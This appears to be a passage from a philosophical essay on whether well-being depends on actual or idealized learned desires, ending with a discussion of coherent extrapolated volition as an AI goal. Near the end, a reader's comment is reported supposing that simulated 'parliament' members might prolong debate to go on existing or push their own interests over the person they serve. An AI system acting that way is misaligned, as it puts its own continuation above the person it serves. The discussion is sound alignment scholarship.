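The woman who loves turning taps, by contrast, could lose her desire and remain very much the same person. Noggle argued in an earlier paper that some desires arise from states of mind cut off from a person's normal beliefs, and he now says that these desires are as far from the core as a desire can be. Her love of taps may be one of them. But it isn't clear why we should disregard it. Noggle wants to correct peripheral desires to serve core ones, and her fondness for taps doesn't interfere with anything. His reason for idealizing justifies correcting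 a desire that rests on a mistake or gets in the way, but not discounting a harmless pleasure just because it is minor.

Noggle describes core desires both as the ones that support many others and as the ones that matter most to us. These are usually the same desires, but they needn't be. A man might love a sister who lives abroad and whom he calls twice a year. Almost none of his other desires depend on his love for her, yet he would be devastated if she died and appalled at the suggestion that he might stop loving her. If supporting other desires is what makes a desire central, Noggle's account treats his love for her as less central than it is.

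Some people will think that Noggle protects too much of a person from idealization. In Shemmer's example of a man whose hatred of gay people shapes his deepest emotions, the hatred appears to be part of the core, so we couldn't idealize it away. Noggle accepts consequences like this. He thinks a theory of well-being should allow that evil people can flourish by satisfying evil desires. But he separates what is good for a person as she is from what kind of person she should be. He compares the first question to which chess move to make, and the second to whether to play chess. So we can tell the man that he ought to change without claiming that changing would serve his current concerns.

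Rosati pressed Noggle with a case that falls between these two questions, that of a man whom Noggle calls Randy. Randy has memorized Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organized his life around her principles. He is puzzled that other people find him rude and dogmatic, and he very much wants to be less isolated. Noggle says that Randy may have two conflicting core values and must use the rest of his core to decide between them, as sailors might rebuild a ship while at sea. This seems reasonable only because Randy wants friends. If he were as indifferent to other people as Rosati's tactless woman, Noggle could say that friendship might make him a better person or give him a more admirable life, but not that it would be good for him as he is.

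Noggle also admits there is no sharp line between the core and the edge, so a change can preserve more or less of a person's integrity. We may therefore not need to decide whether A+ is still A. An A+ who had lost the cellist's love of music but kept his love for his daughter could speak for him about his daughter, but not about how to spend his evenings.

### The inner rational agent

Economists have a similar dispute about what remains of people's preferences once their mistakes are removed. Behavioral economists have shown that choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as how a cafeteria displays its food. Some of them still want to measure welfare by preferences, so they try to work out what people would prefer if they made no errors of reasoning. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object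 that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

Suppose a diner takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display. Infante and his colleagues doubt that the diner has a true preference that the display is interfering with. Even if he could reason perfectly, he might want whichever one caught his eye, and neither choice need be a mistake. So if we removed all his errors, we might still not find a single ranking of cake and fruit.

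Fumagalli presents this as a dilemma. If informed preferences are attitudes people actually have, we have no general reason to think they exist in the well-ordered form economists need. If they are merely hypothetical, they may have too little to do with the person. Fumagalli quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought a self with a radically different brain couldn't judge his welfare because it would be "a different individual altogether". The philosophers make much the same complaint about A+.

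The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and his colleagues that correcting preferences doesn't require believing in an inner agent, and Fumagalli agrees. To call a preference informed, we only have to say what conditions it meets, such as resting on accurate information about the options. These conditions don't imply that a hidden part of the mind already had the preference. Similarly, a teacher can work out what a pupil's answer would have been if not for an arithmetic mistake, without assuming that there is a perfect mathematician inside the pupil.

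The comparison fails for the cake because arithmetic questions have right answers, and the question of whether cake is better for the diner than fruit may not. Fumagalli accepts that some questions have no answer. He uses the work of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better for someone only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice varies with the display, they leave the matter open unless we can show that she misunderstood her options. So the diner's choices don't reveal whether cake or fruit is better for him, but if he never chooses liver when either is available, we can say that both are better for him than liver.

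This is a good answer to the charge that informed preferences require an inner agent, but it is less clear that such preferences determine what is good for people. Fumagalli argues that satisfying them tends to bring higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying uninformed or inconsistent ones, partly because someone with circular preferences can lose money on a series of trades that each looked attractive to her. But this shows only that informed preferences are usually a better guide to what is good for people, and they could be a reliable guide without making anything good. Hausman himself distinguishes finding out what people's informed preferences would be from finding out what is good for them.

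Fumagalli defends only preferences that people can form with accurate information and careful judgment. He calls the version that requires complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities extreme and untenable. His limited version seems safe for most learned desires. The cellist knows what an evening with his cello is like, so he has accurate information. Fumagalli's conditions don't require him to dwell on his childhood until he stops wanting that evening.

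Brandt's idea of "cleaning up" desires is closer to the picture Infante and his colleagues reject, because it suggests that better desires lie underneath the effects of bad learning. Bouton's account of extinction, in which new learning covers the old, already gave us reason to doubt that such desires are there.

### Which changes make someone a different person?

Psychologists have asked people which changes would make someone a different person. *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, reports five experiments. In one, participants considered pills that would each permanently alter one part of a person's mind and judged how much the person would change. Across the experiments, participants thought that changes in moral traits altered a person more than any other mental change. Memories also mattered a fair amount, especially emotional and autobiographical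 ones, while perception and basic mental abilities mattered least.

The same researchers found a similar pattern among families of real patients, whose judgments may tell us more about real people than answers about imaginary pills do. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) reports a survey of 248 people with a family member who had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person when the patient had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behavior, and least likely when the patient had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Moral changes best predicted the feeling, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

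These results give only limited support to the idea that A+ would be a stranger without A's learned desires. Losing interest in the cello isn't a moral change, so participants might think the cellist was still himself. They would probably react differently if he stopped loving his daughter. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people pay most attention to traits that affect social relationships, and indifference to one's own child would affect that relationship. But their experiments didn't involve anyone who lost all her particular attachments but stayed honest and kind, which is roughly the kind of person Brandt hoped his procedure would produce.

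Whether people think someone remains the same person also depends on the direction of the change. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia compared a story about a kind man who becomes cruel after an accident with one about a cruel man who becomes kind. Participants were more inclined to think that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person. A defender of idealization could welcome this, because A+ is supposed to be an improvement on A, but people disagree about what counts as an improvement. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to think that a man's attraction to other men, which he believed he should resist, was part of his true self. If we asked people whether A had survived her idealization, their answers might mostly reflect whether they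 approved of the result.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom raise a different doubt in *Nothing Personal* (2018). They argue that when participants call someone a different person after a moral change, they usually mean that he has become very dissimilar, not that he has ceased to exist and someone else has taken his place. A woman whose husband has dementia may say that he isn't the man she married and still visit him every day because he is her husband. This doubt doesn't affect Noggle's argument, because he was interested only in the psychological sense of identity.

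Whether A+ would be the same person, even in that sense, may not quite settle whether A+ could advise her well. A woman's husband isn't her, but if he knows her well and cares about what she cares about, he can often say what would be good for her. Her four-year-old self would be a terrible adviser, despite sharing her body and her history. We trust the husband's advice because he takes her love for her brother seriously, whether or not he has any affection for the brother.

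## Which learned desires should count?

An adviser who takes a woman's love for her brother seriously has to respect at least one of her learned desires, but perhaps not all of them. Suppose Ana has a free evening and four attitudes that bear on how she spends it, with strengths invented for this example. She wants her brother's company (8), having learned to love him as a child. She wants to sing with her choir (6), which she first joined because people praised her voice. She wants to be comfortable (4), which she never had to learn to want. She is also afraid of dogs (−5) because one bit her, and her brother has a dog.

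Ana can visit her brother, go to choir practice or rest at home. If we count everything she actually feels, the visit comes to 8 − 5 = 3, and choir is best. If we remove everything she learned, only her desire for comfort remains, so resting is best. If Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would end her fear and also cut her desire to sing from 6 to 2, the visit would be best and choir would come last. We could also remove only the fear and keep everything else.

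| What counts | Visit | Choir | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she actually feels | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Only what she didn't learn | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| What survives Brandt's test | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything except the fear | 8 | 6 | 4 |

In this example, what is best for Ana can depend on which of her desires we count, even if her options stay the same. Brandt's test and a ban on learned desires can also give different results, though both remove her fear. Because we invented the numbers, we can't use them to determine whether facing the facts would weaken anyone's love of singing, or which row is right.

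The table is simplified. A real Ana would probably have some unlearned desire for company, so the visit would score above 0 in the second row. Subtracting 5 from 8 also assumes that her fear and her love belong on a single scale. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, argues that the attitudes that make things good for us differ in kind from those that make things bad for us. In one of his examples, Newbie and Diva are violinists at a party. Newbie would be thrilled if the guests listened but doesn't expect them to, while Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Both prefer an attentive audience, but having one is very good for Newbie, and lacking one is very bad for Diva. A single number for each woman's preference would hide this difference. People weigh love against fear when they decide whether to go somewhere, but we can't assume that they do it by subtraction.

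Many people will find the last row the most natural account of what matters to Ana. But she learned her fear, her love of singing and her love for her brother, so we need some other reason to exclude only the fear.

### Acting on something you don't believe

We might decide which learned desires count by looking at how a person learned each of them. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, shows why this is difficult. An eccentric psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone wearing a necktie. Jill also wants to bark at people in ties, but she lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and people customarily greet them by barking. Jack's desire seems alien to him, while Jill's seems to be her own. Barking might relieve Jack's distress, but if a drug relieved it instead, he would apparently gain nothing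 by barking. Jill would still have a reason to bark, because she wants to show her respect.

Conditioning alone doesn't seem to prevent a desire from being a person's own. Hansel, who is easily distracted at work, deliberately conditions himself to want to work, and his new desire seems to be his own. Jack's lack of consent doesn't seem to fully explain the problem in his case either, because consent can itself result from conditioning. Another psychologist conditions Gretel to want further conditioning, and her consent to the next session hardly guarantees that the desires that session produces are hers.

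Noggle thinks that Jack's desire is alien because he acts as if he believed something he doesn't, for instance that he will suffer if he fails to bark. Beliefs ordinarily help to produce desires in the following way:

*If S desires that p, and S believes that q promotes p, then, other things being equal, S will come to desire that q.*

Noggle proposes that a "quasi-belief" can take the place of the belief. Like a belief, a quasi-belief represents the world as a certain way. But a person doesn't form it by considering evidence, can't discover it by introspection, and needn't be willing to assert it. It also doesn't combine with her beliefs to produce new ones. A person's desire is alien if it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts something she believes.

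Part of his evidence is that he cut himself while opening a box and, the following week, felt such a strong urge not to touch the knife that he drew back his hand. He didn't believe he was likely to hurt himself, and he had no thought of removing the knives from his house. He had also seen children learning baseball become convinced that they should put up their gloves, and then flinch anyway. Often only repetition stops the flinching.

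Ana's fear looks similar. She believes that her brother's dog is gentle, but she shrinks from it as if it were about to bite, so her fear is alien on Noggle's account. The quasi-belief behind it is also false, and he thinks that this falsity, rather than its alienness, prevents a desire from making anything good for a person. Some alien desires can therefore still count. Suppose a self-defense student wrongly believes that she should step back from an attacker, but her training has given her an urge to step to the side, which is safer. Noggle would call the urge alien and find something repugnant in how it bypasses her reason, but acting on it would still be good for her.

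Unlike Brandt's account, this one explains how a desire can involve a mistake even if the person believes nothing false. The man who craves condensed milk when he is lonely knows that milk can't love him, but he might quasi-believe that it will comfort him. If so, his craving is based on a mistake, whether or not months of picturing empty tins would remove it.

Whether Ana's desire to sing counts depends on details that her history leaves out. Noggle tells Hansel's story in two ways. In one, a colleague gives him a cookie whenever he works hard, and he eats nothing else all day. He comes to quasi-believe that hard work satisfies hunger, and his desire to work is alien if he believes that hard work doesn't satisfy hunger. In the other, he is well fed, and the cookies make him feel proud of himself. He comes to quasi-believe that hard work promotes self-esteem, and he also believes this, so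 the desire is his own. We could find out which story is true by checking whether he is keener to work when hungry.

We could try the same with Ana. Perhaps she is keenest to sing when she most wants admiration, although she knows nobody has praised her voice for years. Her desire would then seem to rest on a false quasi-belief, and Noggle wouldn't count it. Or perhaps she is keenest when she is lonely, and choir practice does cheer her up. Her desire would then count in full, even though she joined for the same reason in both versions.

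But her love of singing might not strengthen or weaken with any other desire. Noggle's model is of little help here, because it explains new desires by how they seem likely to help satisfy older ones. The cellist loves playing for its own sake, and nothing in his story suggests that he still quasi-believes it will please his mother. If we can't identify a quasi-belief behind a learned desire, we can't discount the desire on the grounds that its quasi-belief is false.

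Noggle also appeals to the experiments in which overtrained rats kept seeking food that had become associated with sickness. He concludes that the training gave them information that was cut off from everything else they knew. But if the rats were acting from habit, their response needn't contain any information that could be false. His examples of the knife and the baseball players seem more persuasive.

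### What a person stands behind

We could ignore the history of a desire and ask whether the person now endorses it. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) begins with a theory on which people benefit from knowingly realizing their values through their own activity. Roughly, a person values something if she cares about it for its own sake, her attitude is stable and adequately informed, and she identifies with that attitude and is disposed to treat it as justifying what she does. Ana thinks of herself as a devoted sister and a singer, and she wishes she weren't afraid of dogs, so her brother and the choir count as values but avoiding dogs doesn't.

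Her desire for a comfortable evening is more of a problem, because it may not be important enough to her to be a value. Raibley imagines someone who sees nice-looking apples at a market, feels like having one, and buys and eats it. This surely does the person a little good, though apples aren't among their values. The same goes for the woman who loves turning taps, unless turning them is important enough to her to be a value.

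People can also endorse the wrong desire. Raibley discusses two cases from Nomy Arpaly. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian and is terrified of acting on her desires. She may identify fully with her wish to avoid sex with women and regard her desire for it as foreign. A woman with severe anorexia may walk away from a piece of cake feeling dignified and self-controlled. If endorsement determined which desires count, avoiding sex with women would be good for Lynn, and refusing food would be directly good for the woman with anorexia, though bad for her overall.

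Raibley finds these results unacceptable. He agrees with Hilary Kornblith that "there is no second-order magic", since people can make the same errors in evaluating their desires as in forming them. Gretel's psychologist could presumably condition her to approve of her new desires too. Raibley doesn't want to rely on better information to change the two women's minds, partly because a very demanding information condition would bring back the alienation objection.

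Raibley instead asks why values matter. Values draw on a lot of information and help people plan and persevere, so they are important for acting effectively over time. But acting effectively also requires drives and emotions. He therefore measures a person's well-being by how closely her life resembles that of someone who functions very well as an agent. Such a person realizes her values, is healthy enough to continue doing so, and revises them in response to experience. Her values also conflict little with her drives and feelings. Satisfying a minor desire helps a little if it doesn't interfere with her values, so the apple and Ana's comfortable evening count after all.

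Lynn does worse on this view because her values conflict with drives and feelings that she can't easily change. So does Claudia, a lawyer Daniel Haybron invented. She prefers wealth and status to happiness, and her job has brought her both, but it has also made her anxious and mildly depressed. Raibley considers the possibility that her parents instilled these ambitions by withholding affection when she pursued anything else. He thinks this fits the case badly, because people who achieve ideals that others imposed on them usually feel calm or empty rather than stressed. He thinks it more likely that the ambitions are her own and the work doesn't suit her temperament, which explains what is wrong with her situation without blaming her upbringing.

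Reducing conflict between attitudes seems desirable, but we still need to know which attitude should change. Ana loves her brother but fears his dog, and she could end that conflict by ceasing to care about him. Raibley's treatment of Lynn suggests that a person should adjust whichever attitude is easier to change. That gives the right answer if a few weeks with a gentle dog would cure Ana's fear. But if her fear were incurable, few of us would think she ought to love her brother less. We would suggest that he keep the dog in another room. A rule that favored whichever attitude was harder to change would also share a fault with Brandt's test, since a desire can be very hard to change without mattering much to the person.

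Raibley's revised view also allows something to be good for a person who doesn't care about it. Good health would be directly good for the woman with anorexia even if she sincerely preferred her present condition. He replies that not every ingredient of well-being has to appeal to a person, even if well-being as a whole does. Anyone who finds the engagement requirement compelling will probably think this concedes too much.

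### Doing without idealization

Perhaps we don't need to sort desires in any of these ways. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) argues that a person's good depends on "our deep, actual desires—whatever those happen to be". He rejects two reasons for requiring the desires to be informed. One is that people want harmful things by mistake. Counting only intrinsic desires deals with many of these cases, such as a thirsty man reaching for a glass of petrol he thinks is water.

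Murphy sees no basis for the other reason, that a desire shouldn't count if a false belief produced it. Ana might have joined her choir because she wrongly thought a man she liked sang in it, and come to love singing by the time she discovered her mistake. It would be odd to tell her that choir did her no good because a false belief led her to join.

Eden Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarizes a paper in which he too argued that theories based on a person's attitudes don't need to idealize those attitudes. He thinks nearly all of these theories have implausible implications about newborn infants, so he has no stake in rescuing them. But he finds it plausible that something like getting what we want is one good among several, and anyone who agrees still has to decide whether the relevant desires are actual or idealized.

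Intrinsic desires that rest on a poor understanding of their object are a harder case than the glass of petrol. Stéphane Lemaire, who also rejects idealization, describes a young man who is enthusiastic about becoming a philosopher but badly misunderstands the career. He gets upset when anyone tries to explain it to him, and he would lose interest if he were about to become a philosopher. On Heathwood's version of the actual-desire account, a person benefits only if he still wants the thing when he gets it, so the career wouldn't be good for the young man.

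Lemaire thinks the career is good for the person who wants it because it matters to him now, and that it will stop being good for him when he stops wanting it. We can still criticize his desire as poorly informed. The disappointment ahead may even justify gently discouraging him, as long as we recognize that we would be asking him to give up something good. Lemaire makes a similar point about wine. Part of the pleasure of learning about wine is finding out what we like and outgrowing some early favorites, and we would miss this if the only wines good for us were those we would choose as experts.

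His main argument is that it is paternalistic to treat something that matters to a person as if it counted for nothing. He thinks the simplest explanation of why this is wrong is that it neglects part of the person's good. But there are other explanations. A doctor who operates on a patient against her will may wrong her even if she needed the operation and gained nothing by refusing it. If so, we can owe it to the young man to consider his enthusiasm without deciding whether the career is good for him.

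Dale Dorsey would keep idealization but use it differently. He argues that its critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles it can play in a theory. As Lemaire explains Dorsey's view, what is good for a person depends on what she actually values, but whether she values something depends partly on how she would respond to accurate information about it. She values it only if she wants it now and would still want it after fully considering what it might be like and making her attitudes minimally coherent. The young man wouldn't still want to be a philosopher, so he doesn't really value that career. If he knew more, he would want to be a political activist, but he doesn't want that now, so activism isn't good for him yet, though Lemaire takes Sobel's view to imply that it is.

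Dorsey's test appears to rule out fewer learned desires than Brandt's. Ana already knows what choir practice is like, including the cold hall and the repetitive scales, and she still wants to go. The praise that first attracted her is a fact about her past, so she can understand what practice would be like tonight without thinking about it. But the test doesn't count desires that people haven't yet acquired. Sobel has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want to, so on this view pineapple can't be good for him until he wants it, however much he would love it.

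### The fear Ana has tonight

Suppose we exclude Ana's fear and therefore tell her to visit her brother. She will still be frightened when she gets there, and the account we used to exclude the fear can still count her distress as bad for her. Noggle distinguishes the good of satisfying a desire from the good of relieving distress, and a false quasi-belief undermines only the first. Raibley notes that many people who tie well-being to values also count anxiety as directly bad. For Pallies, the dog's company is bad for Ana if she is disposed to find it unpleasant, whether or not that disposition is reasonable.

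Advice about tonight therefore has to start from the fear she actually has, as it does in the advice version of an idealized-desire account. If all 5 points reflect how unpleasant the evening would be, the visit is worth 3 points, and she should go to choir. The visit would be better than choir only if her fear lowered its value by less than 2 points.

The last row of the table is more relevant to whether she should try to overcome her fear. On an evening like this one, the best she can do is 6 with the fear and 8 without it, so losing it would gain her 2 each time rather than 5. If the treatment involved unpleasant afternoons worth −20 in total, it would take ten such evenings to make up for them.

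By the same calculation, if Ana lost most of her love of singing and kept her fear, choir would fall to 2, and the best available evening would fall from 6 to 4. This gives us a reason to treat the two differently, although she learned both, because losing the fear would let her have more of what she cares about and losing the love of singing would leave her with less. An actual-desire theorist can accept this reason, because it compares what Ana would get in each case with what she would then want.

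Starting from Ana's fear also draws attention to options missing from the table. Her brother could leave the dog with a neighbor for the evening, which would make the visit worth 8 without changing Ana.

### Desires that have adapted to deprivation

Judging desires by what a person can get from them has a worrying implication. If Ana's choir closed and she couldn't find another, she might be better off if she stopped wanting to sing. By the same reasoning, people whom others have deprived of much more might be better off if they stopped wanting most things.

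Philosophers call desires that have adjusted to someone's circumstances "adaptive preferences". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains one kind, which Jon Elster named after the fable of the fox and the sour grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he tells himself that they are sour and no longer wants them. On Elster's account, the desire changes unconsciously, because wanting something unattainable is uncomfortable.

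These preferences provide the main objection to being lenient about learned desires. For example, a woman named Mira might have grown up in a family that kept her out of school and praised her for never asking for anything. At forty, she wants a tidy kitchen and a husband in a good mood, and she usually gets both. If we count only her actual desires, it seems we must conclude that she is doing well.

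The alternatives may not do better. Mira learned her desires early and thoroughly, so they may survive Brandt's test. She may endorse them as wholeheartedly as Lynn endorses hers. On Raibley's revised view, there could be a problem if she were unhappy or in poor health, but she might be neither. Noggle's account may not help much either. If her upbringing left her with a quasi-belief that asking for things causes trouble, she may well also believe it, and it may be true in her house.

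In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) argues that such cases count against idealization. He thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace people's adapted desires by appealing to what they would want under better conditions, such as greater autonomy. He also argues that an account based on actual desires can explain why the well-being of someone like Mira shouldn't be limited to satisfying her adapted desires. The explanation seems to follow from his general view that what is good for a person changes as her desires change, and that some sets of desires make more good available to her than others. With an education and more friends, Mira might come to want many more things and get a lot of them.

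This lets us hope that Mira's desires will change without dismissing what she cares about now. But Lemaire also thinks that one set of desires can be better than another because it is more coherent or easier to satisfy, and Mira's modest desires do well by both standards. If school gave her twenty new desires and her neighbors frustrated most of them, she might be worse off than before. Raibley complains that, on desire theories, people can increase their well-being by cultivating desires for things they already have or can easily get. Mira's family has more or less done this for her. To show that she would be better off with larger ambitions, Lemaire has to assume she would have a fair chance of achieving them, which may require changes in her village as well as in her.

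Perhaps something other than adaptation troubles us about Mira. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey 2018) argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Many harmless desires are adaptive too. A tennis player might give up her hope of turning professional and come to love coaching, and most of us would admire her for it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner 2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and it distinguishes the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. This seems to work for the coach, but Mira's appraisal may have adapted along with her desires.

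*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences involve a peculiar error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. For example, Mira might say she is happy with her life because she has her freedom, when by "freedom" she has come to mean only that nobody shouts at her. If so, we could criticize her reasoning without discounting every desire her circumstances have shaped. But she might like her kitchen and have no wish to read without making any such error.

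Some theorists of justice would disregard Mira's contentment and hold that she is entitled to opportunities such as an education whether or not she wants them. Jessica Begon discusses the worry that dismissing the strongly held preferences of people like Mira impugns their rationality and further excludes groups that are already marginalized. Begon thinks this criticism confuses two uses of the term "adaptive preference". In any case, we can call it unjust that Mira's family kept her out of school and still accept that her present desires matter. Anyone who wants to help her could start with those desires, much as we did with Ana's fear. If she already wants to read her daughter's letters for herself, reading lessons would help her do that, and they might also give her a taste for books.

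## Do the objections apply to coherent extrapolated volition?

Reading lessons would help Mira get something she already wants. A more ambitious helper might work out what she would want if she had gone to school, and act on that instead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI far more capable than any human should do something like this for everyone. He was asking what goal engineers should give such an AI if they learned to do so reliably.

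In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A gives him what he asked for but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky therefore says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, and that we find it by imagining ("extrapolating") a Fred who knows where the diamond is.

The full proposal requires far more extrapolation. The AI would act on what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Extrapolated wishes are coherent where many people's strongly agree and few people's strongly conflict.

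Extrapolation can remove Fred's attitudes as well as his mistakes. In another example, he decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, although he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Fred presumably learned to hate Steve, but the extrapolation weakens his hatred partly because he wants to be rid of it. Under Brandt's test, it doesn't matter which desires a person wants to lose.

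A later explanation of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns against trying it with the first very capable AI anyone builds. It also says the AI should leave a matter alone when people's extrapolated wishes about it disagree. Nearly everyone would presumably still want not to be killed, so the AI should prevent killings, but it shouldn't choose anyone's pizza toppings.

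### A definition or a procedure?

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson compared coherent extrapolated volition with "ideal advisor" theories, Rosati's name for accounts like Railton's. They reasoned that an AI might have to extrapolate individuals before it could determine where humanity agrees, and that an extrapolated individual is much like A+. Sobel's objections to A+, such as that she couldn't fairly compare lives she had lived one after another, might therefore also apply to the AI's extrapolations.

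But Muehlhauser and Williamson also stress that ideal advisor theories define what is of value for a person, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. The AI would extrapolate a person's volition only to learn what is of value for her, and it would only need to do so accurately enough. If its method got her health and friendships right but misjudged her taste in films, it might still be good enough to use.

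Treating extrapolation as a procedure for finding something out would answer Enoch, because such a procedure can be wrong and so is worth improving. But this answer assumes that what the procedure is meant to find doesn't depend on its result, and Arbital pairs the proposal with a theory on which what is right, for a given speaker, just is what the speaker's extrapolated volition favors. Anyone who accepts that theory faces Enoch's objection again. The answer is more useful to someone who thinks, say, that a person's actual desires determine her good and that extrapolation is a convenient way to correct her beliefs.

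It is also not obvious that a procedure can tolerate more vagueness than a definition. In the comments on the post, one reader argued the reverse, that a good theory of what makes something a heap of sand should be vague because heaps are, whereas a procedure has to return an answer. The patient deciding about her operation shows how both sides can be right. If she would want it after one accurate film and refuse it after another, a theory can imply that neither choice is better for her. A machine still has to do something, but it could leave the decision to her. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to consult a programmer or shut down safely, rather than guess, when people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory.

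The engagement requirement still matters when extrapolation is used as a procedure and not as a definition of well-being. The tactless woman can ignore a philosopher who wrongly concludes that her good lies in a life of sympathetic attention to others. But a powerful machine that reaches the same conclusion may rearrange her life, and that mistake would be much harder to reverse.

### Distance from the present self

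Yudkowsky anticipated part of this worry. He measured the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. She would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation, need a long education before a medium-distance one seemed obvious in retrospect, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He thought people helping a friend should stay within the short range, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

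Yudkowsky gave machines more latitude, but he wanted distance to weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't follow. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

This rule deals well with desires that extrapolation adds, but less well with desires it removes. If the cellist's distant self had a passion for tax law, the machine wouldn't enroll him in a course. A distant self who had merely lost interest in the cello would issue no warning, so the cellist could go on playing, though nobody would speak up for his playing if it needed protection. But a distant self who thought he had wasted his life on the cello might well say "stop", and the rule gives a warning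 more weight than a recommendation. Within the same essay, however, Yudkowsky came to regard these rules as features of a pleasant world that people might choose to live in, and no longer as a settled part of the machine's starting instructions.

The distances also measure whether a person would understand his extrapolated volition better than they measure whether he would agree with it. The cellist can easily understand that he would stop loving the cello if he pictured his mother's applause often enough. He doesn't see why that should matter, though after enough picturing he might find it obvious. That would make it a medium-distance extrapolation, even though he isn't missing any knowledge now.

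Another part of the proposal protects the cellist more directly. The machine should count only the desires and traits that a person would want it to count, and it should determine these before working out what else he wants. The cellist would surely want his love of playing counted. This resembles the second half of Rosati's two-tier test, since he has a say in which imagined versions of himself can represent him. But "would want" is ambiguous. If the machine consults him as he is, it will count his love of playing, but by the same rule it will count a contented bigot's hatred. If it consults a version of him who has already lost interest in playing, that version may see no reason to include it.

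The requirement that people's wishes agree also helps, because most particular attachments aren't widely shared. Hardly anyone else shares a woman's love for her brother, so the machine would leave her to it. The desires that an extreme form of Brandt's procedure would spare, such as those for food, safety and some company, are also the ones on which people are most likely to agree. So an idealized self with no particular attachments, who makes a poor adviser for one woman, might do less damage when her wishes are combined with those of billions of others. She could still do some, because actual people widely share a wish to keep whatever particular loves they have, and if extrapolation removed the loves, it might remove that wish as well.

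### A parliament of one person's selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single A+ with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and appoint some of them as members. They would vote on what to do for that person and could trade votes. The woman who at twenty wants to keep touring and at sixty wishes she had trained as a nurse would have members representing both outlooks. Nobody would have to live several lives and forget each in turn, so Sobel's problems with amnesia would disappear.

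They acknowledge that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that the members might still decide that the actual person would be better off dead. They also acknowledge that if most paths led to madness, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad", and that sufficiently accurate simulations might themselves be people to whom we owed something.

One reader of the post asked why voting should settle how to weigh one person's outlooks when it hasn't settled how to weigh different people's interests. Another worried that the members might not serve the original person. They might prolong the debate to go on existing, or each might push for the life that would make her most like that member.

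A parliament could protect the cellist's love of playing if only some paths of idealization destroy it, but not if the method itself does. Suppose the parliament has ten members, and Brandt's procedure removed the love of playing in seven of them. The other three could give up votes on his diet and holidays, which they care about less, in return for evenings with the cello. This is a real improvement on a single A+, who would have had a seven in ten chance of not caring about playing. But if the procedure removed the love of playing from all ten, none of them would bargain for it, and adding ninety more members treated in the same way wouldn't help.

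Choosing members from different ages doesn't reliably fix this. A member extrapolated from the cellist at eight might never have loved playing, because at that age he only wanted to please his mother. If we reserved a seat for the actual, unextrapolated man, he would defend the cello, but the protection would then come from him and not from the variety of the idealized members.

The bargaining rules matter too. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one version of the parliament, in which a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create a hell for the others, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. The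 note concerns a parliament of humanity, but the calculation is the same for a parliament of one person's possible selves, which, as Noggle pointed out, could include a neo-Nazi.

### Changing the beliefs and keeping the values

In comments on the post, Yudkowsky describes an alternative that seems more promising for learned desires. He imagines an AI that predicts someone will drink from a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. If the AI can separate her values from her beliefs, it can replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and work out that she would then choose water. This is close to Hubin's view that a friend should correct the investor's beliefs and take her aims as they are.

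He applies the same idea to comparing lives. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat the strength of that future craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it judged possible experiences by his current values, which include some concern for whether his future desires are satisfied. The AI would need an accurate model of how he would react to each life, but wouldn't need to have those reactions itself.

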